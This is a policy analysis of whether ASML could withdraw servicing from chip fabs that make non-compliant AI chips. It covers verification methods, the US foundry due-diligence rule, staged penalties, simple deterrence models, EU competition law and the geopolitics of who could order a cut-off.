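Licences like those for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC in China could in principle also limit which AI chips a fab makes, and equipment makers could withdraw support if the fab broke those limits. Nobody appears to have published a full proposal for this, but researchers have described most of the parts separately. The United States already requires chip manufacturers to find out whether an order is for AI chips.

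Put together, the parts would form a procedure with five steps:

1. Governments define an AI chip and decide what makes one compliant.
2. The fab states in writing, perhaps every quarter, which designs it has made and in what quantities.
3. Someone independent of the fab checks the statement.
4. If the fab has broken the rule, the equipment maker withdraws support in stages: a warning, then no upgrades, then no parts, then a shut-off.
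5. Once the fab has fixed the problem, the maker restores support.

### What researchers have proposed

The closest published idea comes from *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which describes "guarantee processors", small security chips that would accompany AI chips and either prove what the AI chips are doing or stop them from breaking agreed rules. To prevent sabotage of these processors during manufacture, the paper suggests locking some of the fab's machines to a single approved design. A representative of an international body would have to authorise each of these machines before it could make anything else.

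This proposal would use the equipment itself to control what a fab makes, but it is designed for a fab that makes only one product. TSMC makes more than 10,000 different products across its fabs, so a representative there would constantly have to authorise changes.

In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rate the readiness of several ways to intervene in chip manufacturing. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. They give a high rating to shutting down fabs verifiably, because satellite images and electricity use can show that a fab has stopped. Restricting equipment and materials gets a medium rating, as does inspecting fabs to check that they make only authorised designs. Checking that new chips carry the right governance hardware gets a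 low rating.

They also outline a moratorium on producing new AI chips. Rival countries would only have to confirm that nobody was making cutting-edge chips, which is much simpler than judging individual designs. As a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium alone.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes production quotas for AI chips, a tamper-proof ledger of every batch of wafers, and factory audits. It suggests that governments could pressure violators by cutting off access to ASML's machines or "denying upstream support from vendors", which is the closest it comes to proposing conditional servicing. It doesn't specify which support to withdraw first or how a violator would get it back.

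Later proposals don't seem to have filled the gap. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight plans for international AI agreements. Six would track chip production, three would inspect fabs, two would cap production and two would restrict exports of fab equipment. The paper's categories don't include conditional servicing, though they do include halting production at any fab that can't be tracked.

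Much of this interest in fabs arises because data centres are hard to find. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that tracking chips through their narrow supply chain is more reliable than searching for secret data centres, partly because a developer could spread one training run over many sites. They also recommend whistleblower programmes and interviews, which could expose false claims about chip production.

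Other proposals act on the chips after they leave the fab. In January 2025, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, suggested adding a security chip to industrial-scale computing hardware (Buterin, 2025, *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*). The hardware would keep running only if it received signatures once a week from three international bodies. The same signatures would work for every device, so the bodies couldn't switch off one company's hardware and spare another's. He wanted to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years at a critical time, as quoted by Windows Central.

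A critic called the plan naive without military enforcement. According to Coinlive, Buterin replied that cheating would require months of preparation to make new hardware, not just flipping a few switches. His answer holds only if someone is monitoring the fabs. A fab that secretly made AI hardware without the security chip would undermine the scheme, and making support conditional on compliance is one way to discourage this.

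### Defining a compliant chip

US export law already defines AI chips by their total processing performance and their performance per unit of area. Aarne and Petrie consider this definition imperfect but workable. They point out that after the United States revised it in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds. They would probably exempt consumer graphics cards, provided nobody could stockpile them, even though the best are not much weaker than data-centre chips. Governments would have to keep renegotiating the thresholds as chips improved.

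Defining a compliant chip is harder, because the necessary hardware doesn't exist yet. One candidate is offline licensing, a cryptographic mechanism that lets a chip operate only while it has a licence (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*). *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that enough of the chips would be in use four years after that. If the companies started in January 2027, the first chips would arrive between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, and they would become common between 2032 and 2034.

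A weaker version could come much sooner. Al Ramiah and colleagues think offline licensing could be ready within a year if chipmakers added it to existing chips by updating the firmware (the basic software that controls a device). But they rate its resistance to tampering as low.

The type of mechanism determines whether a fab can be held responsible for it. One design that Ansari describes scatters 10,000 security blocks across an AI chip. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would have fewer than 400 million, less than half a percent of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The fab would print these blocks along with the rest of the chip, so its masks would show whether they were there.

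Another company could add a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure after the wafers had left the fab, and firmware also comes later. A fab could truthfully state that it had followed an approved design on every wafer while an assembler in another country left out the enclosure. Withdrawing the fab's spare parts over this would be unfair and not very useful. Support for the fab could depend on circuits within the chip, but anything added later would need a separate condition on the companies that package and assemble chips.

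### Finding out what a fab makes

An experienced chipmaker can be misled about whose chips it is making. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on China (2026) says TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that ordered them as if for its own products, but the wafers ended up with Huawei. The deception came to light in October 2024, when the analysis firm TechInsights found a part made by TSMC inside Huawei's Ascend AI processors. TSMC faces a possible $1 billion penalty.

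ASML would have known even less than TSMC. A lithography machine has to identify and align the mask, but it can print the pattern without any information about what the circuit does. ASML says it can't see customers' proprietary data, so it would need information from elsewhere to decide when to withdraw support. Its engineers could report what they noticed during visits, but customers would then have a strong reason to keep them away from anything revealing.

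**Mask and design records** let inspectors check a chip design before the fab starts production. Fabs already compare masks with design files to find defects. An inspector could compare the masks with a registered copy of an approved AI design and would notice if somebody had removed the security blocks. If a fab made 30 AI designs with 70 masks each, and checking a mask took four hours, one inspection machine could check all 2,100 masks in just under a year. These numbers are guesses, but they suggest a few machines would be enough.

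An undeclared AI chip is much harder to recognise. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a US rule for foundries (companies that make chips to other companies' designs), gives two reasons. A foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even if the foundry can look, the file may not clearly show the chip's performance. US officials preferred to rely on the production process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which it can work out with the company that packages the chip.

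**Wafer counts** can reveal production that a fab has left out of its statement, but they have to be very accurate. Suppose a fab makes 100,000 wafers a month, 20,000 of them for AI chips. If each AI wafer yields 60 good dies and each finished accelerator uses two, the fab can supply 600,000 accelerators a month. Hiding another 1,000 AI wafers, 1% of its total output, would let it supply 30,000 undeclared accelerators a month.

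ASML's pulse counts might not be accurate enough, because different products need different amounts of light. If that left an uncertainty of 5%, the fab could hide 5,000 wafers a month, enough for 150,000 accelerators. The batch ledger that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would be better, because inspectors could compare it with factory output and shipping records. But even a perfect count wouldn't have exposed the Sophgo order, because TSMC knew about all the wafers and was mistaken only about what they were for.

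**On-site inspectors** could confirm that the mask in a machine matches the records and that the fab has no hidden production line. For the facilities that make guarantee processors, Aarne and Petrie suggest security cameras and at least one person from each major bloc of countries at all times. Covering one post around the clock takes five people, so three blocs would need 15 people per fab. This would cost very little compared with running a leading-edge fab, and there are few such fabs. The fab's owner would probably worry more about protecting its secrets than about the cost, since the inspectors might come from countries with rival chipmakers. Inspectors also couldn't tell what a wafer was for by looking at it.

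**Checks at packaging** come closest to revealing a chip's purpose. Most high-end AI accelerators combine large logic dies with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a fast type of DRAM. A packaging company can see this combination without understanding the circuit. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM and that TSMC dominates the packaging method used for frontier AI chips. Inspectors could also compare memory deliveries with finished products. If each accelerator needs eight stacks and a packager has received eight million, it should have produced about a million accelerators, after allowing for unused or broken stacks.

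The drawback is that a fab could produce many non-compliant dies in the three months before a wafer reaches packaging, although inspectors could still keep those dies from becoming usable products.

Finished chips also need testing, because someone could alter a design or disable its security circuits after manufacture. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing one guarantee device in every thousand at random. With a sampling rate of p, the chance of picking at least one of n altered devices is

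1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each device had a 0.1% chance of being sampled (p = 0.001), inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one of 1,000 altered devices, and a 95% chance with 3,000. Sampling can catch only devices that reach the inspectors, so it would miss a batch that the fab never declared.

The table compares how well each check would deal with three kinds of cheating.

| Check | Undeclared extra wafers | An AI chip described as something else | An approved design with its security blocks removed |
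|---|---|---|---|
| Mask and design records | Weak, if the fab reuses a registered mask | Moderate | Strong |
| Wafer counts | Strong, if accurate | None | None |
| On-site inspectors | Strong | Weak | Moderate, if they can check masks |
| Packaging checks and sample tests | Weak, if the packager is in on it | Strong | Strong |

Mask records and packaging checks would be the main way to identify chips, while wafer counts and inspectors would make it harder to hide production. A serious scheme would need both kinds of measures.

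### The US foundry due-diligence rule

The 2025 rule for foundries is the best existing test of what a fab makes. It took effect on 16 January, and foundries had to comply from 31 January. Before then, they had a list of warning signs, one of which was a product with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A customer could avoid that warning sign by ordering dies with fewer transistors and having another company combine them later.

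Under the new rule, foundries and packaging companies must presume that a logic chip is a restricted AI chip if it uses a process labelled 16/14 nm or smaller, or has non-planar transistors. They then need a licence to export it to any country. BIS originally provided three ways to overcome the presumption:

- The US government has approved or authorised the chip's designer. The first list had 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Other designers based in Taiwan or certain allied countries could count as authorised if they gave the foundry information for its quarterly reports to BIS, such as product names and quantities.
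- The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other countries under a US arms embargo, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- One of 24 approved packaging companies gives the same attestation.

For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

The foundry estimates a die's transistor count by multiplying its area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre, so nobody has to count them or open a design file. If a process fits 140 million, a die reaches the limit of 30 billion at 214 square millimetres, a quarter of the largest area that a standard EUV machine can expose at once. The limit applies to the total for all the dies in a package, so a designer can't avoid it by dividing a large chip into small ones.

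A transistor count is still a crude measure of what a chip does. Some laptop processors have more than 30 billion transistors, and for these the rule relies mainly on trust in companies such as Apple. The count also can't show whether a chip is compliant, because an H100 with the security blocks described earlier would have almost the same number of transistors as one without them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since changed the rule twice. Authorised designers had until 13 April 2026 to apply for approved status, but BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. Those that apply in time can remain authorised for another 180 days.

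Meanwhile, some people doubted that the rule was still in force. Its worldwide licence requirement had first appeared in the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader set of controls on AI chip exports. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the Diffusion Rule. In August 2026 the House Select Committee on China asked BIS to confirm that foundries still had to comply with the foundry rule. As far as the committee knew, TSMC and the other foundries had been following it all along.

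The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in effect since 19 November, removed the uncertainty: it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule but kept and tightened the foundry presumption. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, says foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers that are neither approved nor authorised. 이's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (2026) reports that BIS sharply reduced the fast route through approved packagers to stop Chinese companies from using shell companies in other countries. The change also affects Samsung's foundry business and Korean packaging companies.

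As of 5 December 2026, the rule is in force and stricter than it was at first. BIS evidently decided that a packager's attestation wasn't enough when it knew little about the designer. Any scheme that relies on what fabs and packagers say about their products could have the same weakness.

The US government has gone further for some exports to China. A January 2026 rule requires applicants to certify that their chips are below set performance limits (Federal Register, 2026) and to have them tested by an independent laboratory in the United States (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). A conditional-support scheme could likewise require both a signed statement and an outside test.

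None of these rules makes servicing depend on the result. A foundry that breaks them risks fines and other penalties, but ASML keeps servicing its machines. The rules also apply only to exports, so they don't cover a chip that an American fab makes for an American data centre. A condition on servicing could cover that chip, because the fab needs ASML wherever its customers are.

### Withdrawing support in stages

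A warning period would give everyone time to find out who was at fault. If a customer had deceived the fab, as Sophgo deceived TSMC, the fab could stop the order and hand over its records. Withdrawing parts at that point would punish a company for cooperating. If the fab had altered the masks itself, the machine maker could shorten the warning period or skip it.

The next step would be to stop upgrades. The effect builds slowly and is easy to reverse, so it would be a sensible penalty for late reports or refusing to admit inspectors.

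Withdrawing parts is supposed to be much more serious, but it would stop production of other chips before AI chips. In the fab that makes 100,000 wafers a month, AI chips use only 20% of capacity and are likely to be among the most profitable products. If machines began to fail, the fab could use the remaining ones to make AI chips.

| EUV machines still running | AI wafers a month | Other wafers a month |
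|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 50% | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| 20% | 20,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 |

This assumes that every wafer needs the same machine time and that the fab can freely switch machines between products. Real fabs are less flexible, but they would surely try to protect AI chip production to some extent. In the earlier 60-day failure model, the share of machines still running falls to 20% after about 97 days with no spares and after 180 days with one spare per machine. Until then, the fab could keep making all its AI chips.

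Suppose the scheme allows 30 days for a warning and 90 days without upgrades before it stops supplying parts, and the fab has one spare per machine. AI chip output wouldn't begin to fall for 300 days. If none of the fab's AI chips were compliant, it could make six million accelerators in that time.

However, the fab would lose sales long before then. With only 20% of its machines running, it would make 80,000 fewer wafers a month for other customers, a loss of $1.2 billion in monthly sales at an assumed $15,000 a wafer. Withholding parts would therefore act more like a very large fine than a direct limit on AI chips. It might persuade a commercial fab to comply, but one whose government was willing to subsidise it could carry on for months.

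A shut-off would immediately stop the fab's entire output of 100,000 wafers a month, only a fifth of which are for AI chips. With three months of work in progress, about 300,000 wafers would be left unfinished, 240,000 of them for other products. Some would spoil if they waited too long between steps. Phone makers, carmakers and hospitals that had nothing to do with the breach would run short of chips.

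Shutting off a fab's lithography machines would also affect the other products made there, which weakens one of the usual arguments for governing AI through hardware. O'Gara and colleagues point out that high-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, or fewer than one in 400,000, so rules aimed at them need not affect much else. That reasoning applies only to rules about the chips themselves. The percentage also far understates the share of wafers that AI chips take up in the fabs that make them.

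A government could reduce the damage by blocking something more specific to AI, such as packaging or high-bandwidth memory for the offending design, which would leave the fab free to make other chips. This seems a better first response to most breaches than withdrawing servicing, which could be reserved for a fab that refuses to cooperate. It would work less well if the fab's owner also controlled the packaging and could get memory elsewhere.

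The terms for restoring support should be clear from the start. The fab might have to destroy the altered masks, account for every non-compliant chip, and let inspectors check its next few batches. Support could then return in stages, beginning with parts. The fab also has to believe that complying would restore its support. YMTC could not believe this once it was on the Entity List.

Chip output would take time to recover after support resumed. Engineers would have to restart and recalibrate the machines, and new wafers would then take about three months to finish processing. A one-month shut-off could easily disrupt deliveries for several months.

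### Chips already in use

Even an immediate shut-off would affect only future chips. Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips in use and makes another 8 million a year. Halting production for six months would prevent 4 million new chips, so at the end of the halt there would be 10 million chips instead of 14 million, or 29% fewer.

The halt would have a larger effect if new chips were much more powerful than old ones. If each new chip were twice as powerful, the world would have 44% less computing power than without the halt. But the effect would be delayed, because companies would continue to package finished wafers and install chips from stock.

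The real number of existing chips is higher. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. With 20 million in use, the same six-month halt would leave the world with only about 17% fewer chips than without the halt.

Unlike a halt in production, Buterin's scheme could stop chips that were already running, provided they had the security chip. A halt couldn't quickly reduce existing computing power by the 90% he wanted. If owners retired 10% of their remaining chips each year and nobody made any more, it would take about 22 years.

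A rule that all new AI chips must be compliant would take a long time to cover most of the stock. In the example, if nobody retired any chips, 8 million of 18 million would be compliant after one year and 32 million of 42 million, or 76%, after four, and reaching 90% would take more than 11 years. Compliant chips would account for a large share of total computing power sooner, because they would be newer and faster. For older chips, Aarne and Petrie suggest a census based on chipmakers' sales records, then recalling some of the chips and adding governance hardware to them.

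A halt could have a much larger effect if it came before a period of rapid growth. In 2025, Barnett and colleagues cited forecasts that AI computing power would grow tenfold in two years. If it did, a two-year halt at the start of that growth would leave the world with a tenth of the computing power it would otherwise have had by the end. Companies could still use the chips they already owned to train more dangerous systems, and better algorithms would let them do more with those chips each year.

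## Whether a threat to withdraw support would be believed

Conditions on servicing change what a fab does only if the fab expects to lose support when it breaks them. That expectation doesn't have to be strong. In the simplest model, a fab complies if

p × L > C

where p is the chance of losing support after a breach, L is what the loss would cost the fab, and C is the cost of complying. Suppose complying costs $0.5 billion and losing support costs $30 billion. A 1.7% chance (0.5 divided by 30) is then enough to make compliance the cheaper choice.

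Both figures are invented, but $30 billion is a plausible loss for the fab in the earlier example. That fab sells 100,000 wafers a month at about $15,000 each, so the loss equals 20 months of sales.

### How likely a cut-off has to be

The 1.7% figure depends heavily on compliance being cheap and the cut-off being long. If customers refused to buy compliant chips, the example fab could lose a year's sales of AI wafers, worth $3.6 billion. If its own government punished it for obeying foreign rules, complying might cost $10 billion. The table shows how likely a cut-off would have to be in each case to make complying worthwhile.

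| Cost of complying | Cut-off costs 20 months' sales ($30 billion) | Cut-off costs 3 months' sales ($4.5 billion) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | 1.7% | 11% |
| $3.6 billion | 12% | 80% |
| $10 billion | 33% | Never worth complying |

A fab's chance of losing support after a breach is the chance of detection multiplied by the chance that the threat is then carried out. If inspectors catch half of all breaches and the fab expects a cut-off in 5% of the cases they catch, it will put the overall chance at 2.5%. That is enough to deter a breach only in the cheapest case.

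The model also assumes that a fab keeps its support if it complies. If it could lose support anyway, for instance in a trade dispute, compliance only reduces the risk, and the condition becomes

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

where p₁ is the chance of losing support after a breach and p₂ is the chance of losing it despite complying. If p₂ is 5%, p₁ has to reach 6.7%. The unavoidable 5% also represents an expected loss of $1.5 billion, so the fab would have good reason to spend money on needing ASML less.

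### What ASML would lose

ASML would have to carry out its threat only after the fab had broken the rule, and doing so would cost ASML money. According to ASML's *Annual Report 2025*, its largest customer bought €7.8 billion of machines and services that year, up from €4.7 billion for the largest customer of 2024. The top two customers together accounted for 38% of sales. *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control* (Casteels, 2026) identifies TSMC as the largest.

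At ASML's average gross margin of 53%, losing €7.8 billion in sales would cost it about €4.1 billion in gross profit, more than a third of its 2025 operating income. That loss would be serious but survivable, since ASML ended 2025 with €13.3 billion in cash and short-term investments. ASML is also becoming less dependent on Taiwan, at least for now. heise online's *Lithography systems* reports that South Korea, home to Samsung and SK Hynix, accounted for 45% of ASML's revenue in the first quarter of 2026.

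Ending support for a single fab would cost ASML much less. ASML doesn't publish its service revenue from EUV machines, but suppose they bring in half of its €8.2 billion from service and upgrades. Each of the 314 machines would then bring in about €13 million a year, and a fab with 50 of them about €650 million. ASML could probably sell any new machines the fab had ordered to other customers, since Reuters' *ASML CEO sees tight supply in booming chip market* reports that its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expects chip supply to stay tight for the foreseeable future.

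The longer-term damage is harder to estimate. The blogger guywj argues in *The Limits of Leverage* that ASML's technical lead depends on constant collaboration with its best customers, so cutting one off would slow ASML's own progress. TSMC could also respond on behalf of all its fabs by postponing orders or withholding the production data that ASML uses to improve its machines. A threat against one fab therefore carries little risk for ASML only if the fab's owner doesn't retaliate.

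### The cost to everyone else

Most of the damage from a shut-off would fall on the fab's customers rather than on ASML or the fab. The example fab supplies enough dies for 600,000 AI accelerators a month. Its customers would sell these for $18 billion, at an assumed price of $30,000 each, which is twelve times what the fab earns from all its wafers. Phone makers and others would also lose sales.

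In November 2024, ASML forecast that world chip sales would pass $1 trillion by 2030. If a shut-off stopped fabs responsible for a fifth of those sales for three months, buyers would go without $50 billion worth of chips. That figure excludes the cars and servers that couldn't ship without them.

Fab owners know that any government would hesitate to cause that much damage. But the companies that stand to lose the most would press the fab to comply. One day's accelerator sales, at $18 billion a month, would more than cover the $0.5 billion cost of compliance, so Nvidia or another large customer could pay it. The threat could therefore work without anyone carrying it out, provided that compliance is cheap and the customers don't object to compliant chips. If the customers wanted non-compliant chips, they would lobby against enforcement instead.

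### Why ASML is in a weaker position alone

ASML could decide on its own to stop servicing a fab that made non-compliant AI chips. Stopping during a service contract would probably breach it and let the fab claim damages. Letting the contract expire would be legally safer, but the fab would know in advance when service would end.

Competition law is another obstacle. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits companies from abusing a dominant market position. On 3 September 2026 the European Commission adopted new guidelines on how it applies the article to conduct that excludes rivals. CDE Almería's *The Commission adopts EU Guidelines on abusive exclusionary conduct by dominant undertakings* (2026) lists refusal to supply as an example of such conduct. A company with less than 40% of its market is unlikely to count as dominant, according to Crowell & Moring's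 *European Commission publishes landmark guidelines on exclusionary abuses by dominant companies* (2026). ASML's share of the overall lithography market is far above 40%, and it has no competitor in EUV.

Dominant companies don't have to serve everyone. Under the strict test from *Bronner*, a 1998 case about newspaper delivery, a refusal is abusive only if the customer has no real substitute, the refusal would eliminate competition and the company has no objective justification. The EU's Court of Justice has since limited where that test applies. In *Android Auto*, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the court didn't apply it to a digital platform that its owner had developed partly for other companies to use. The court seemed to accept only narrow justifications for refusing access, such as the platform's integrity and security. The ruling suggests that judges might not accept a company's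 views on AI policy as a justification, although an EUV machine isn't a digital platform.

These tests mainly protect competitors, and TSMC doesn't compete with ASML except in servicing the machines it owns. A better precedent for TSMC is *United Brands* (1978), in which the court held that a dominant company can't stop supplying a long-standing customer who follows regular commercial practice. ASML could reply that making dangerous AI chips isn't regular practice, but that would be difficult to argue if no law prohibited them. It could also argue that EU law doesn't cover a refusal to service a fab in Taiwan. That argument would be weak if ASML refused to service Intel's EUV fab in Ireland, and even in Taiwan's case EU law might apply if the refusal harmed chip buyers in Europe badly enough.

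A law requiring ASML to withdraw support would remove most of these problems. Competition law doesn't normally punish a company for doing what its government forced it to do, and a legal ban usually excuses a supplier from performing a contract. ASML would also face penalties if it kept servicing the fab, which would make the threat more believable. TSMC couldn't change the outcome by offering ASML more orders. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that being unable to back down often strengthens a negotiator's position.

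A legal duty to withdraw support does much less to make the threat believable if officials can waive it. IO+ reports that the US government let Nvidia keep selling advanced chips to China in exchange for a quarter of the proceeds. Reiners (2026), in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*, expects the White House to have discretion over how aggressively it applies the MATCH Act. A fab that doubts ASML could legally relent might still expect to make a deal with the president.

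### Who could give the order

The Dutch government is the obvious candidate to make such a threat, because it already licenses ASML's exports. It does so under the EU's Dual-Use Regulation and additional national measures, as the foreign ministry said in Reuters' *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool*. The regulation lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security or human rights. Nobody has tested whether the danger from an AI chip made in an allied country would count as such a reason.

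A Dutch export ban would also miss parts shipped from ASML's sites abroad. The company makes or assembles parts of its machines in San Diego and Wilton in the United States, Pyeongtaek in South Korea, and Linkou and Tainan in Taiwan. A spare part shipped from San Diego to a fab in Arizona never passes through the Netherlands, so the Dutch government would need to instruct ASML directly as well as control exports.

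Casteels points out that the Netherlands has restrained ASML only under American pressure. It withdrew the licence for EUV exports to China in 2019, after its prime minister visited the White House, and added more controls in 2023. In autumn 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in Nijmegen, but it suspended its order in November after China blocked exports of Nexperia's chips and carmakers ran short. Fab owners would surely remember that reversal if the Netherlands threatened to withdraw support for their machines.

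The EU would be better able to withstand retaliation than the Netherlands, but its member states mostly control their own exports. *Chips Act 2.0 and beyond* (Schenk, 2026) proposes moving decisions about exports such as ASML's to the EU level, so that the Netherlands no longer faces the consequences alone. The EU's strongest existing trade tool is the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which allows it to restrict trade with a country that tries to coerce it. In January, the German research institute SWP (2026) noted that the EU had never used the instrument and that the procedures were fairly lengthy. The instrument also wouldn't apply here, because a fab that makes the wrong chips isn't coercing anyone.

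The United States has the most complete set of tools. IO+'s *ASML, The Netherlands or the EU* reports that American controls covered only ASML machines with at least 25% American technology until Washington cut the threshold to zero. The Select Committee on the CCP argues that existing law can reach any foreign chipmaking machine, because each one contains chips made with American technology. More simply, Washington can use ordinary export law to stop ASML's EUV light sources from leaving the country, because ASML develops and builds them in San Diego, at a division that grew out of the American company Cymer. The light source contains the parts of an EUV machine that wear out fastest.

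An American order would be the hardest for ASML to refuse. But American companies buy most of the AI chips that the threatened fabs make, and some of those fabs are in the United States. An American threat is therefore believable against a Chinese fab but much less so against TSMC. A Dutch order without American support would be even less believable, because the United States could respond by withholding light sources. A joint order would be the most convincing, but the two governments would have to agree on what counts as a compliant chip.

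### Pressure on ASML's other suppliers

Germany also matters, because ASML can build only as many machines as the German company Zeiss can supply with optics. Zeiss has an exclusive arrangement with ASML, so it could not undermine the threat without harming itself. But the German government could press the Dutch government to keep Zeiss out of a dispute with Taiwan or the United States.

China can put pressure on the supply chain even though it has no EUV machines. Tom's Hardware's *EU negotiates sanction swap with China to rescue critical ASML supplier* reports that a German coatings company that supplies ASML faced shutdown without Chinese rare earths, and that in October 2026 the EU was negotiating a sanctions swap with Beijing to rescue it. Taiwan and South Korea could act against the ASML factories on their own territory, and ASML warns investors that a government could nationalise its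 assets. Stopping those factories would also hurt the host country's fabs, so such measures might work better as threats than if carried out.

### European proposals to use ASML

European writers were describing ASML as a bargaining chip before the disputes of 2026. Van der Lugt (2024), in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip*, argued that American pressure on the company was a European problem and not just a Dutch one. The European Council on Foreign Relations later suggested banning exports of ASML's DUV machines in response to Chinese limits on rare earths, according to *European think tank suggests punitive DUV machine export ban* (Tom's Hardware).

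The idea was then applied to the United States. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on some European countries over Greenland, but later said in Davos that he would not impose them "for now" and would not use military force, according to Chatham House's *Trump's Davos speech backed off escalation in Greenland* (2026). guywj describes calls around that time for Europe to build and weaponise its own economic chokepoints. In June a US government order made Anthropic suspend foreign access to its most advanced models, and Europeans went without them for nearly three weeks, which strengthened the argument that Europe needed something to bargain with.

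Europe 2031's *Summary* (2026) describes a scenario in which Washington issues an ultimatum for direct control of ASML in 2031. To avoid this, it recommends that the Netherlands, Germany and France form a coalition with countries such as Japan, South Korea and the UK. The members could use their combined position in the supply chain to secure access to advanced AI or demand safer models. Japan and South Korea would add coating machines, photoresist and memory, and retaliation would no longer fall on one small country.

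Kritika Maheshwari and Otto Barten made the proposal closest to conditional servicing in the Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant*. *You can’t address AI’s risks by banning ASML’s exports* (van Gerven, 2026) reports that they would let ASML sell its most advanced machines only to buyers that uphold the rule of law and whose AI work is peaceful, safe, sustainable and under democratic control. Their main target is Terafab, a chip venture planned by Elon Musk. Such a threat would be easier to carry out against a new company than against TSMC, because ASML would only have to decline an order. But ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has been in contact with Musk about Terafab, which suggests that ASML sees a potential customer. Van Gerven shares their concern about AI but thinks only international agreements can restrain it.

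Not everyone in Europe wants to use ASML this way. Peter Wennink, Fouquet's predecessor, said in November that Europe should have told others to keep their hands off the company and didn't need to use it against anyone (Nieuws.nl's *Oud-topman Wennink verwijt Europa nalatigheid bij beschermen ASML* (2026)). Fouquet has criticised the EU's plans to control chip supplies. According to Blackman's summary in *ASML’s warning for Europe*, Fouquet thinks no region controls enough of the AI supply chain to direct outcomes that way. Both men have an interest in keeping politics out of ASML's business, but their doubts fit what happened with Nexperia.

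Most of these proposals are about tariffs, rare earths or access to American AI, and even Maheshwari and Barten would require buyers to be sustainable as well as safe. Fab owners could reasonably conclude that a mechanism built for AI safety would soon be used for other purposes. In the earlier model, this raises the chance of losing support despite complying, which weakens the incentive to comply.

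Requiring several governments to approve a cut-off would make it much harder for any one of them to cut off a compliant fab over tariffs, and the threat could still deter breaches. Suppose three governments must all agree, and each has a 70% chance of doing so after a proven breach. If they decide independently, all three agree 34% of the time. If half of breaches are detected, a fab that commits one has a 17% chance of losing support, still ten times the 1.7% needed to make compliance worthwhile when it costs little. The arrangement could include the fab's own government, although its chance of agreeing might be well under 70%.

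### How customers could prepare

A fab that took the threat seriously would also look for ways to survive it, and the simplest is to stockpile parts. In the earlier 60-day failure model, 50 machines need about 300 spares to run for a year. At an assumed $2 million each, these would cost $600 million and protect $18 billion in sales. Complying would cost less, at $0.5 billion, and remove more of the risk. But the stockpile would also protect the fab against a cut-off for reasons unrelated to AI chips, so the less the fab trusts ASML and the governments behind it, the more attractive stockpiling becomes. Spares would not help against a remote shut-off unless the fab could also break the lock.

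ASML would notice if a fab ordered several times its usual number of parts, and might not be able to supply them quickly. The fab would have to build up its stock over years, before any dispute.

Learning to service the machines independently would take longer. ASML says engineers with the right expertise are scarce, usually can't be hired from other industries, and need more time to learn as the machines become more complex. TSMC is better placed than anyone to train its own engineers, but it would still need parts. Competition law might not help an independent service company get them. In *Case T-712/14* (2017), the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's rejection of a complaint by independent watch repairers about Swiss watchmakers' refusal to sell them spare parts.

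Contracts could give customers some further protection. A fab could negotiate long notice periods, ownership of the parts stored nearby, and large payments if ASML chose to withdraw support. It could also ask ASML to deposit drawings and source code with a third party, who would release them if support ended. ASML would be very reluctant to agree to this, and export controls might block the release. No contract could make ASML break the law, so a fab has another reason to fear a government's order more than ASML's own decision.

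Few alternatives to EUV exist outside China, and none is close to replacing it. Nikon and Canon have no EUV machines, but Canon sells a nanoimprint machine, which presses a pattern into a soft layer on the wafer like a stamp. Canon delivered one to a research institute in Texas in 2024, but defects and alignment are still problems for the most advanced logic chips.

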